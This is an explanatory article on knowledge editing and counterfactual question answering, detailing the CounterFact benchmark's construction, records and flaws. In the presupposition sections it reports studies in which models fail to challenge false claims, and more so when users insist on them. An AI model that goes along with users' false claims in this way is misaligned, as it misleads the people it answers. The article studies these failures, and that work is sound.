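# Counterfactual question answering and the CounterFact benchmark: can new facts override what a language model already knows?

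## What it means for a language model to know a fact

Counterfactual question answering tests a language model on facts that contradict what it learned earlier. A researcher picks a fact the model already gets right, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and tries to make the model answer Rome instead. The researcher can introduce the false fact by changing the model's internal numbers directly, training the model further, or putting a passage before the question. Ordinary text almost never puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a model that gives this answer most likely got it from the new material. The best-known collection of such false facts is CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

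We can meaningfully say that a new fact has displaced an old one only if we have some way to tell that the model knew the old one.

### From a fact to a probability

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that choose among about 50,000 tokens at every step. During training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody enters facts directly, but text about the Eiffel Tower often mentions Paris, so a model that predicts such text well has to give "Paris"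 one of the highest probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a tuple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A prompt expresses the subject and relation and stops just before the object. Researchers can then measure the probability the model assigns to "Paris", "Rome" or any other candidate. Before CounterFact, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) turned facts of this kind into fill-in-the-blank sentences and scored each model by how high it ranked the true word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary.

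Answers longer than one token take a bit more work. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

An answer's score is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used both this product and a version that corrects for length. Geva and colleagues looked only at the first token, so "Wash" could count as "Washington".

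Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, which turn the products into sums. The margin between two answers is the difference between their log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Rome 0.03. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −3.51, so the margin for Paris is 3.0, which makes Paris about 20 times as probable as Rome (e³ ≈ 20). If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, the logarithms become −2.30 and −0.92, the margin for Paris is about −1.4, and Rome is four times as probable as Paris. The margin doesn't measure the remaining 0.50 of the probability, which belongs to other answers.

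*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) defines the margin on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For single-token answers, the two definitions give the same number, because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount.

In this literature, a model's prior knowledge is whatever it answers from its weights before anyone edits it, trains it further or adds a passage to the prompt. The answer need not be true, so a model that gives the wrong capital a much higher probability than any other answer still has prior knowledge in this sense.

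### Where the answer comes from

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which starts out as a code for the token and its position. Every layer adds two things to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the hidden state to a set of sliders, one for each property the text might have. The layers push these sliders up or down.

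Attention moves information between tokens, and in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time. It has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear step σ between them, so an input x gives the output W₂ σ(W₁x). The first matrix responds to patterns in the hidden state, the non-linear step suppresses weak responses, and the second matrix adds the information that training has associated with the remaining patterns. This is why researchers often compare an MLP to a key-value memory, in which the patterns are the keys and the second matrix supplies the values.

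Beckmann explains how a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a feature for the person, which triggers facts about him stored in the weights, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Attention then carries this information to the last token, "plays", and the model outputs "basketball". The model gets this word from its weights, since it does not appear in the prompt.

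Experiments on real models find something similar to this idealised case. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's tokens in a band of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the model's answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect concentrated in earlier layers. From these and further interventions, they infer that early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the representation of its last token, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, and attention then extracts the attribute that fits the relation. The attention heads that extract it often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored.

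Researchers mostly credit a model's MLP layers with storing facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for this from probing and editing studies strong, and much work on changing facts assumes it. But it may not hold for every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the usual pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Their tests disagreed at first, because restoring those attention layers in a damaged run helped a great deal, while feeding them damaged values barely hurt. The two kinds of test agreed only when the researchers zeroed the layers' output. The models in their main comparison have at most about 1.5 billion weights, so the result is a reason for caution about Qwen but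 doesn't settle how Qwen models store facts.

### One right answer is thin evidence

A language model can give a fact a high probability after one prompt and still fail to produce it after another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had already been trained on other capitals in five formats, including questions and commands, while the other had been trained only on statements. Both copies then completed the training sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was instead a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right.

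Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the second copy. But when the researchers took the hidden state that "The capital of X is" produces just before the answer and put it in the same place in the list entry, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. So the weights already held the fact, and the list entry had failed to bring it out.

Much larger models show a related gap between encoding a fact and knowing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that closely resembles the original text, here a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. The model knows the fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly more often than not. Two of the questions ask for the object in different wordings, and two reverse questions ask for the subject. On 2,150 facts,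 GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% unless they could reason step by step before answering. The standard is strict, since failing one question is enough, and the reverse questions account for part of the shortfall, but the models had still encoded most of the facts they failed to recall.

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by degree. They pair correct answers with plausible wrong ones and calculate the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher, averaged over different phrasings of the question. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier that reads its hidden states. Across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier's scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities did. On 9% of the questions, the classifier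 ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

An edit that makes a model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" to one prompt may not replace the fact, because the model may still answer "Paris" to another prompt. Even if it stops answering "Paris", it may still store the original fact.

Philosophers have asked whether any of this counts as knowing. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) counts successful edits, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, among the promising signs that models represent facts and do not merely track which words go together, though it regards the research as being at an early stage. Beckmann suggests treating the associations in the weights as something like standing beliefs, which are present whether or not the current text activates them. The experiments can go ahead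 without settling this question, since they measure which answers a model gives to which prompts.

### Ways to give a model a new fact

The simplest way to give a model a new fact is to put a passage containing it in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, and the effect lasts only as long as the passage is there.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new text. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning all the weights as the most straightforward method, but one that is prohibitively expensive at scale and tends to make the model forget other things.

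Training an adapter takes far fewer resources than training the whole model, because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added set. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

Direct editing means computing a change to a few chosen weights, typically in the MLP layers that seem to hold the fact, rather than training the model on text. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues published with CounterFact, works this way.

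A hypernetwork is a second network that outputs changes to the language model's weights. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one that produces an adapter for a given document in under a second.

Knowledge editing covers methods that change a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact but otherwise behaves as before. Papers use the terms differently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, count prompting as a form of editing, although it doesn't change the weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks, whereas *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* uses "injection" for both.

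The difference between modifying and injecting a fact matters in practice because a new fact about an unknown subject doesn't have to override an existing answer. Cheng and colleagues found that adapters generated by hypernetworks, which store new facts well, often fail when the document contradicts something the base model has already learned.

### Why replacement matters

Most of the practical interest comes from models learning false statements in training and from true statements going out of date. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that a model may still place Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after his move to Inter Miami. Regulations and prices also change. Retraining a large model for each correction would be impractical, and if a correction worked for only one wording, users would get different answers depending on how they phrased the question.

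Removing knowledge from a model requires more reliability than updating it. Slocum and colleagues point to work that trains models on false documents in order to corrupt dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate applications. A model that still gives a footballer's old club one time in ten is a nuisance, but the same failure rate would leave dangerous technical knowledge accessible, because someone who wants it can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives the original answer.

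False statements are also useful for studying training itself. Slocum and colleagues argue that control over what a model takes to be true could be a powerful tool for AI safety, provided that the model treats the implanted information as genuine knowledge and does not just repeat it. Testing this requires separating what the new training taught from what the model already knew, which is hard with a true fact because the model may have seen it in earlier training.

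## How counterfactual questions differ from factual recall

"Where is the Eiffel Tower?" tests factual recall. The only correct answer, "Paris", is short and anyone can look it up. Srivastava and Memon (2024) reviewed 52 question-answering datasets in *Towards Robust Evaluation*. They call questions like this factoid questions and list counterfactual reasoning separately, among the field's emerging tasks.

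The correct answer to a counterfactual question need not be true. People use the term loosely for tasks that test quite different abilities, and the same answer can be correct in one task and wrong in another.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" | Italy | Reasoning from a supposition |
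| Contradicting passage | A passage that puts the tower in Rome, then "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome | Answering from the text and not from memory |
| Plain question after a change to the weights | "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome | Whether the edit or training worked |
| False presupposition | "When did the Eiffel Tower move to Rome?" | It didn't; it is in Paris | Noticing and correcting a mistake |

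A counterfactual question requires the model to suppose one thing and keep other facts unchanged unless they depend on it. If the question supposes that Paris is in Italy, the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris, so the model should answer that the tower is in Italy. The supposition applies only to that question, and a model that then told another user that Paris is in Italy would have failed.

When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, "Rome" is correct only because the researcher has decided that the model should follow the passage. That rule suits a system that looks up current documents before answering, but not one that might retrieve a hoax.

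The plain question is the only one of the four that mentions neither Rome nor Italy, so a model that answers "Rome" must have got the answer from its weights. CounterFact asks questions this way, so it measures the edit or the training run more than any skill of the model.

A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. When a question contains one, the model should keep its original answer and correct the user. So the model should accept "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" when a reference passage states it but reject it when a user's question assumes it, and it has to work out from the context which case applies.

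### Hypotheticals

The best-known set of hypothetical questions is IfQA, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They searched Wikipedia for passages with causal words such as "because" and "lead to", gave paid workers batches of 20 passages, and asked them to write "if" questions about at least ten of them. One or two other workers then checked that each question made sense without its passage and that the answer was right. In total, 188 workers produced just over 3,800 questions. One question is which mountain would be the highest if Mount Everest lost 300 metres. Everest would drop from 8,848 to 8,548 metres, below K2's 8,611, so the answer is K2.

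The systems of the time did badly. GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to 25% of the questions from memory and to 27% when it reasoned step by step. Adding passages from a keyword search raised this to 46%. A smaller model that Yu and colleagues trained on the dataset got only 225 of 540 questions right even when the search had found the right passage. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the difficulty remains. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often rely only on their stored knowledge.

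A model can answer some IfQA questions correctly without setting aside a known fact. About three quarters of the answers are copied from the Wikipedia passage. For example, one question asks when the Tokyo Olympics would have started if Covid-19 had not spread. The answer is 24 July 2020, the original date, which a model may remember. The Everest question is a better test because its answer is K2, and no true sentence names K2 as the world's highest mountain.

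### Passages that contradict memory

Researchers often use entity substitution, described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), to create passages that contradict what a model already knows. They start with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. If the answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, software replaces every mention of it in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the correct answer to the unchanged question. In the paper's example, a passage about the First World War is changed to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US fought.

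The substitute usually has the same type as the original and comes from another question in the dataset. Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd substitutes (the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter) and harmless ones, such as "Simon Peter", which leave the meaning intact. They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured a memorization ratio:

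memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model answers "Germany" in 20 cases out of 100, "Taiwan" in 50 and something else in 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the other 30 answers, though they are failures too.

The main model, a version of Google's T5 trained on real search queries, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. For questions that were in the training set, or whose answers were, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

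It is less clear that these models were drawing on general knowledge of the world. A model that answers correctly with the original passage in view may have read the answer there rather than known it beforehand. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training data and 1.5% for the others. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise traced the effect almost exclusively to fine-tuning. Much of what looked like stubborn prior knowledge probably came from models repeating answers they had seen in recent training.

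The quality of the passage also affects whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In one, models kept their original answer 47% of the time under entity substitution. In the other, a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent contradicting passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to better evidence in the 2024 study, though the two studies also used different models.

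When Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to the training set, the 27.1% ratio fell to 1.9%. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. If the passage says that Brazil borders both Belarus and Romania, the model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. They also included empty and irrelevant passages, for which the correct passage-based answer was "unanswerable".

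An ordinary T5 model with 11 billion weights answered correctly on 66.8% of the contradicting passages. Training on substituted passages raised this to 79.6%, and adding unanswerable cases raised it to about 85%, whether the model gave one answer or two. With an empty passage, the model that gave two answers got only 31% right from memory, and 7% where the answer had not appeared in its fine-tuning data.

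Even perfect obedience to a passage wouldn't show that stored knowledge had changed, since a passage leaves the weights alone.

### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

People often ask questions with false presuppositions without realizing it. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built the dataset CREPE from about 8,400 questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. One person asked how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question presupposes that both forces act on the same object, but they act on different objects. Yu, Min and colleagues treat a correction as the proper reply to such questions, following an argument Kaplan made in 1978.

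Annotators relied on the comment with the most votes under each question to decide whether a presupposition was false. People who could read that comment scored 85.1 out of 100 at spotting false presuppositions, on a measure that gives equal weight to questions with and without them. People who had to search the web scored 70.9, and the best model without the comment scored 67.1. Many human errors came from ambiguous questions or websites that disagreed.

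Newer models still leave many false claims unchallenged. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that ranged from neutral to insistent. Reasoning models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the failure rate rose to 37–70%.

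Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods which catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones. In one test on questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues estimated from 100 real chat questions that about 13% of such questions contain a false presupposition. At that rate, a model that answers the question without checking its assumptions does better overall than one that checks every assumption.

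A test of whether new facts override a model's knowledge can mislead. A model that accepts anything a user tells it will seem easy to override, and a model that rejects every surprising statement will seem to have firm knowledge. Neither result shows much about how well the model knows the fact being tested, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

### The argument for testing with false facts

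Teaching a model something false seems an odd way to find out whether it can learn something true. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A correct answer about a true fact may come from what the model had already learned, so it is weak evidence that an edit, further training or a passage worked.
2. Before this intervention, the model was unlikely to give the chosen false answer.
3. Nothing else changed that could have produced the false answer.

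If all three hold and the model now answers "Rome", the intervention caused the switch.

In *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) argue that training on true passages may reward a model for recalling the answer, whereas a false answer has to come from the text. Their experiments support this. A T5 model trained on about 19,000 false passages scored 65.7 on average on six other question-answering datasets, against 62.4 for one trained on a true dataset about four times as large. Tests of model editing have a similar problem. Meng and colleagues note that standard tests often used new answers that the model already considered likely. On one such test, GPT-2 XL scored 22% before any editing.

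A test of whether new facts can override what a model knows needs a fact that the model already gets right. Invented facts would also keep old knowledge from affecting the result, but the model would have no original answer for them to replace.

How likely the false answer was beforehand depends on the fact and the model, and sometimes an unedited model already prefers it to the true one. The false answer may also be easy to guess. Only a handful of answers are common when the question asks for someone's native language, so a model that has lost the original may guess the new one by luck. Longpre and colleagues saw something similar with people's names. On familiar questions, the model was more likely to adopt a substitute name if it belonged to a famous person.

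The obvious remedy is to measure the false answer's probability both before and after the intervention. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) do this for passages in *COFFEQA*, keeping a false example only if the model gives the intended answer and the altered passage makes that answer more predictable. A more basic check is whether the "false" answer is actually false. Köksal and colleagues first removed generated answers that matched the true one word for word. A second filter then classified more than 45% of the rest as correct answers in another form, such as "Plutos" for "Plutus".

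The premise that nothing else changed is the hardest to satisfy, because an intervention usually does more than supply one fact. Training on short question-and-answer pairs also teaches a model to reply in that format, which may account for a later improvement. Training on substituted passages teaches a model to trust passages in general. Substitution can also disrupt a model's answers without contradicting anything. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

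An altered passage can even help a model recall the original fact. The two-answer model of Aharoni and colleagues recovered the true answer from memory in 45% of cases when it had a false passage, but in only 31% when the passage was empty. They suggest that the model picked up hints from the altered text. For example, if a passage names an actor as the first person to walk on the Moon, the rest of the sentence still points to Neil Armstrong.

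*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which turns documents into adapters, controls for most of these problems. It makes two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value given for one fact, turns each copy into a separate adapter, and asks both adapters the same question. If each adapter returns the value from its own copy, a shared format or a lucky guess can't explain the difference. For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean training one copy of a model on Rome and another on Madrid. The paper also asks questions using the adapter for an unrelated passage, which would expose a method that changes answers indiscriminately.

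### From a new answer to an override

With these controls, a switch from "Paris" to "Rome" shows that the intervention changed the model's answer to that question, but this alone doesn't show that the new fact has replaced the old one.

The model should also give the new answer when the question is worded differently, as in "Which city would I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a conflict within a model's own knowledge, where it answers the same question differently depending on the phrasing. An edit that works for only one wording creates this conflict. Meng and colleagues give an example in which they tried to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After one kind of fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but when the prompt began "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it wrote about his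 discovery of radium. Getting an edit to hold when the sentence is reversed is harder still. ROME, their own method, needs one edit to give a landmark a new city and another to give that city the landmark.

An edit should not change facts about neighbouring subjects. The Louvre is still in Paris, and a model that places it in Rome has learned to say "Rome" about French landmarks. In the Curie example, two editing methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

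Some other answers should change because they follow from the new fact. If the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and a visitor from Paris has to travel to see it. An edited model needs the same skill here as a model answering a hypothetical. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes this skill as leaving the factual world and following a premise to its consequences. But it isn't always clear how far the consequences should go. For example, the new fact doesn't settle whether Gustave Eiffel's company still built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. A fair test therefore has to keep to consequences that nearly everyone would accept.

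The new answer should also withstand a challenge, such as "Are you sure? I thought it was in Paris." If the model immediately changes its answer, the old fact may still be there. But Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models agree more with both true and false claims when the user states them more strongly, so the model may just be agreeing with the user. Testing it with Madrid as well would help to separate these explanations. If the model switches to Paris but not to Madrid, it probably still has the old fact, but if it switches to whichever city the user suggests, it may just be agreeing.

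A perfect score on any of these tests is too much to expect. Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 often failed to recall true facts that it had encoded, so it is reasonable to compare a model's score on a new fact with its score on a true fact that it knows about equally well. If the model places the Colosseum in Rome for nine out of ten wordings, then nine out of ten is about the most we can expect for the Eiffel Tower's new location.

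## How the CounterFact dataset was built

CounterFact contains 21,919 false facts, each with several prompts for checking whether an edit holds when the prompt is reworded and whether it leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues built most of the dataset automatically from ParaRel, a collection of facts and prompts, and Wikidata, a public database of facts.

There seems to be no dataset called "Counteract", so the name is probably a misspelling of CounterFact. The similarly named *CounterBench* (2025) is a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, but it uses invented words such as "Ziklo", so a model has no prior knowledge to override.

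### The earlier test

Before CounterFact, a standard test for editing methods was zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset from 2017. Each record has a question, its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. In one record, the model has to learn that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, dates from 1958. The unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia, ended.

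Every answer in zsRE is true, so a model may assign it a high probability even before any edit. Peter Hase and others pointed out this weakness of standard tests in 2021.

The check for damage was also weak. The unrelated question came from a random record, and an edit about a Swiss tank is unlikely to disturb what a model knows about an Australian strike. Before editing, GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of these questions correctly, so there were few correct answers for an edit to damage. Meng and colleagues then tried seven editing methods, and the score stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%.

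CounterFact replaces zsRE's random question with questions about other subjects that share the original answer. Plain fine-tuning cut GPT-2 XL's score on these questions from 78.1% to 40.4%, whereas it lowered the score on zsRE by one percentage point. The two scores are calculated differently, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

Meng and colleagues also wanted to see what an edited model writes at length. None of the five datasets they compared with CounterFact tested whether longer text agrees with the new fact or whether it remains fluent.

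### Building a record

ParaRel, published in 2021, has several hand-written templates for each relation, such as "___ plays the sport of", and any suitable subject can fill the gap. If T(r) is the set of templates for a relation r, then filling each one with the subject s gives a set of prompts P(s, r) for the same fact.

Each CounterFact record comes from one ParaRel entry, in seven steps:

1. Take a true fact (s, r, o). Its subject, relation and object all have entries in Wikidata.
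2. Draw a false object o* from a weighted sample of ParaRel facts with the same relation.
3. Pick one prompt from P(s, r) as the rewriting prompt, which states the edit.
4. Pick two others from P(s, r) as paraphrase prompts.
5. Search Wikidata for other subjects s′ for which (s′, r, o) is true, put them into the templates, and sample ten of the resulting neighbourhood prompts.
6. Sample ten generation prompts from a short list written by hand for the relation. These ask for the fact indirectly and let the model write on.
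7. Collect Wikipedia articles about subjects for which (s′, r, o*) is true, as reference texts.

Drawing the false object from the same relation keeps it plausible, since a language is replaced with another language, or a city with another city. Meng and colleagues don't explain the sampling weights. If the weights reflect how often each object occurs, English will appear as a false mother tongue far more often than Tamil.

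The neighbourhood prompts are the main improvement on zsRE. For the Eiffel Tower, the search might return the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues expected a model to represent such subjects similarly, so that a change to one would easily affect the others.

### One record in full

The first record in the dataset changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. *CollabEdit* (2024), a paper on merging edits from several parties, reproduces the full record.

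| Part of the record | Example | What a successful edit should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompt | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | English |
| Paraphrase prompts (2) | "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" | English |
| Neighbourhood prompts (10) | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | French |
| Generation prompts (10) | "Danielle Darrieux was born in" | Text that fits a native English speaker |
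| Attribute prompts (10) | "Barack Obama, speaker of" | English |

Each paraphrase prompt begins with an unrelated sentence, which the table doesn't show. For example, one reads "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". The sample record that Meng and colleagues print, which moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, has no such sentences, but the released records do. When a model fails a paraphrase prompt, the cause may therefore be the new wording or the unrelated sentence.

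This may also give ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, an advantage, because ROME computes each edit with short random texts in front of the prompt, while their fine-tuning baseline was trained on the prompt alone.

The ten neighbourhood prompts cover only eight people, because step 5 samples prompts rather than subjects. François Bayrou, a politician, appears three times. The eight count as Darrieux's neighbours only because they share her native language, and none of them is an actor. An edit could therefore damage what the model knows about other French film stars without affecting the score on these prompts.

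The ten generation prompts use only three distinct wordings. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux was born in" each appear four times, and "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" appears twice. The birthplace prompt is a loose test of the edit, since a native English speaker can be born in France.

The reference texts for this record are Wikipedia articles about native English speakers, and text that the model generates about Darrieux should use similar words. This comparison probably works better for the Gazi University record, because articles about organisations based in Glasgow are likely to mention Glasgow, whereas an article about an English-speaking novelist is mostly about novels rather than the English language.

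The attribute prompts are about people for whom the new answer is already correct, including J. R. R. Tolkien, Meryl Streep and George Washington. The released record includes these prompts, but Meng and colleagues do not mention them when describing the dataset.

### The totals

Meng and colleagues give these figures for the whole dataset:

| Item | Total | Average per relation | Per record |
|---|---|---|---|
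| Records | 21,919 | 645 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20,391 | 624 | 1 |
| Objects | 749 | 60 | 1 |
| Counterfactual statements | 21,595 | 635 | 1 |
| Paraphrase prompts | 42,876 | 1,262 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood prompts | 82,650 | 2,441 | 10 |
| Generation prompts | 62,346 | 1,841 | 3 |

An average of 645 records per relation works out at 34 relations.

The totals probably count each distinct prompt once. Each of the 21,919 records has ten neighbourhood prompts, which would make 219,190, but the total given is 82,650. Each record also has one counterfactual statement, but the total for these is 324 lower than the number of records.

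All the records about native French speakers draw their neighbourhood prompts from the same pool, so the same prompts recur. On average, each neighbourhood prompt would appear in two or three records. The neighbourhood results for different records are therefore not fully independent, and a few prompts that are difficult for a model can lower the score for many edits.

The table gives three generation prompts per record because it counts only distinct prompts, while the records list ten, including repeats. Meng and colleagues repeat the prompts because the model chooses its words partly at random when it writes a longer text, and repeating them gives it several chances to produce something relevant.

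### Later versions

CounterFact has about 1,500 more records than subjects, so some subjects appear more than once. This isn't a problem if a researcher edits one fact, tests the model and restores the original weights before the next edit. But in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted to make thousands of edits to the same model, and two records might then require different answers to the same prompt.

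They removed these conflicts with a simple rule. No two edits i and j may have

sᵢ = sⱼ and rᵢ = rⱼ but oᵢ ≠ oⱼ,

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the new answers. If one edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, another can't make him a professional footballer.

The filtered version is usually called Multi-CounterFact. David Bau's research group lists the original file at 43 MB and the filtered one at 41 MB (Bau Lab, 2022). If the records are similar in size, the rule removed roughly a thousand of them.

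The rule catches only direct conflicts. One edit could move Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow and another could place the university in Sweden, and both would pass because they change different relations.

*CollabEdit* had GPT-3.5 write a second, conflicting edit for existing records, such as one that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to Spanish. When GPT-J received both sets of edits, its top answer matched the first set 49% of the time, down from 92%.

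*Dataset Card for "counterfact-tracing"* describes a simpler version of CounterFact, with one prompt, one true answer and one false answer for each of the 21,919 facts. It is convenient for studying how a model recalls a fact, but it has no paraphrase or neighbourhood prompts, so it can't be used to test whether an edit holds when the prompt is reworded or changes answers about similar subjects.

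Researchers still use CounterFact as a standard test. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses it with zsRE, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses the Darrieux record to illustrate editing through the prompt. In that example, the prompt lists other made-up facts about people's native languages to show the model when to adopt a new fact and when to leave an answer unchanged.

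The names of the prompt types have changed over time. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* uses "locality prompts" for questions about the same relation but other subjects. Meng and colleagues' neighbourhood prompts share the record's original answer, but locality prompts needn't. For example, for a record that changes a man's mother tongue from Dutch to English, one locality prompt asks for Charlie Chaplin's native language. The paper uses "neighborhood prompts" for openings such as "Lyon's twin city is known for", which resemble the original generation prompts. Neighbourhood scores in different papers may therefore come from different kinds of prompts.

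### What the design builds in

Most CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, even though researchers use the dataset to study question answering. This format suits GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which continue a text, but people usually ask a chatbot a question. The experiments with invented capitals showed that a model can produce a fact in one format and miss it in another, so a model that succeeds on CounterFact may not give the same answer in a conversation.

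Some of the sentences also invite a continuation other than the answer. The natural continuation of "Danielle Darrieux, a native" is "of" and a place name. A model can have the right language stored and still give "French" and "English" low probabilities here. The main scores avoid this problem by comparing only the original answer with the new one.

A more serious problem is that the new fact doesn't always contradict the old one. CounterFact treats every relation as having a single correct object, which is reasonable for a university's headquarters but not for twin cities. One record changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila, though a city can have several twins. Another changes the instrument of the musician Toko Yasuda from guitar to piano, though many musicians play both. Either new fact could be true alongside the old one, so these records are poor tests of whether one fact has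 replaced another.

In other records, including five of the first 19, the original answer is part of the subject's name. For example, the dataset lists Ferrari as the maker of the Ferrari F40 and Icelandic as the language of the film *The Icelandic Dream*. A model may give the original answer to such a prompt by copying a word from it, even if the edit has changed what the weights store about the subject.

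Each relation has only 60 possible answers on average, which makes lucky guesses more likely. An editing method could do well on the rewriting and paraphrase prompts by making the model answer "English" whenever a question concerns someone's language. The neighbourhood prompts are meant to detect this, so a high paraphrase score without them is weak evidence that an edit worked.

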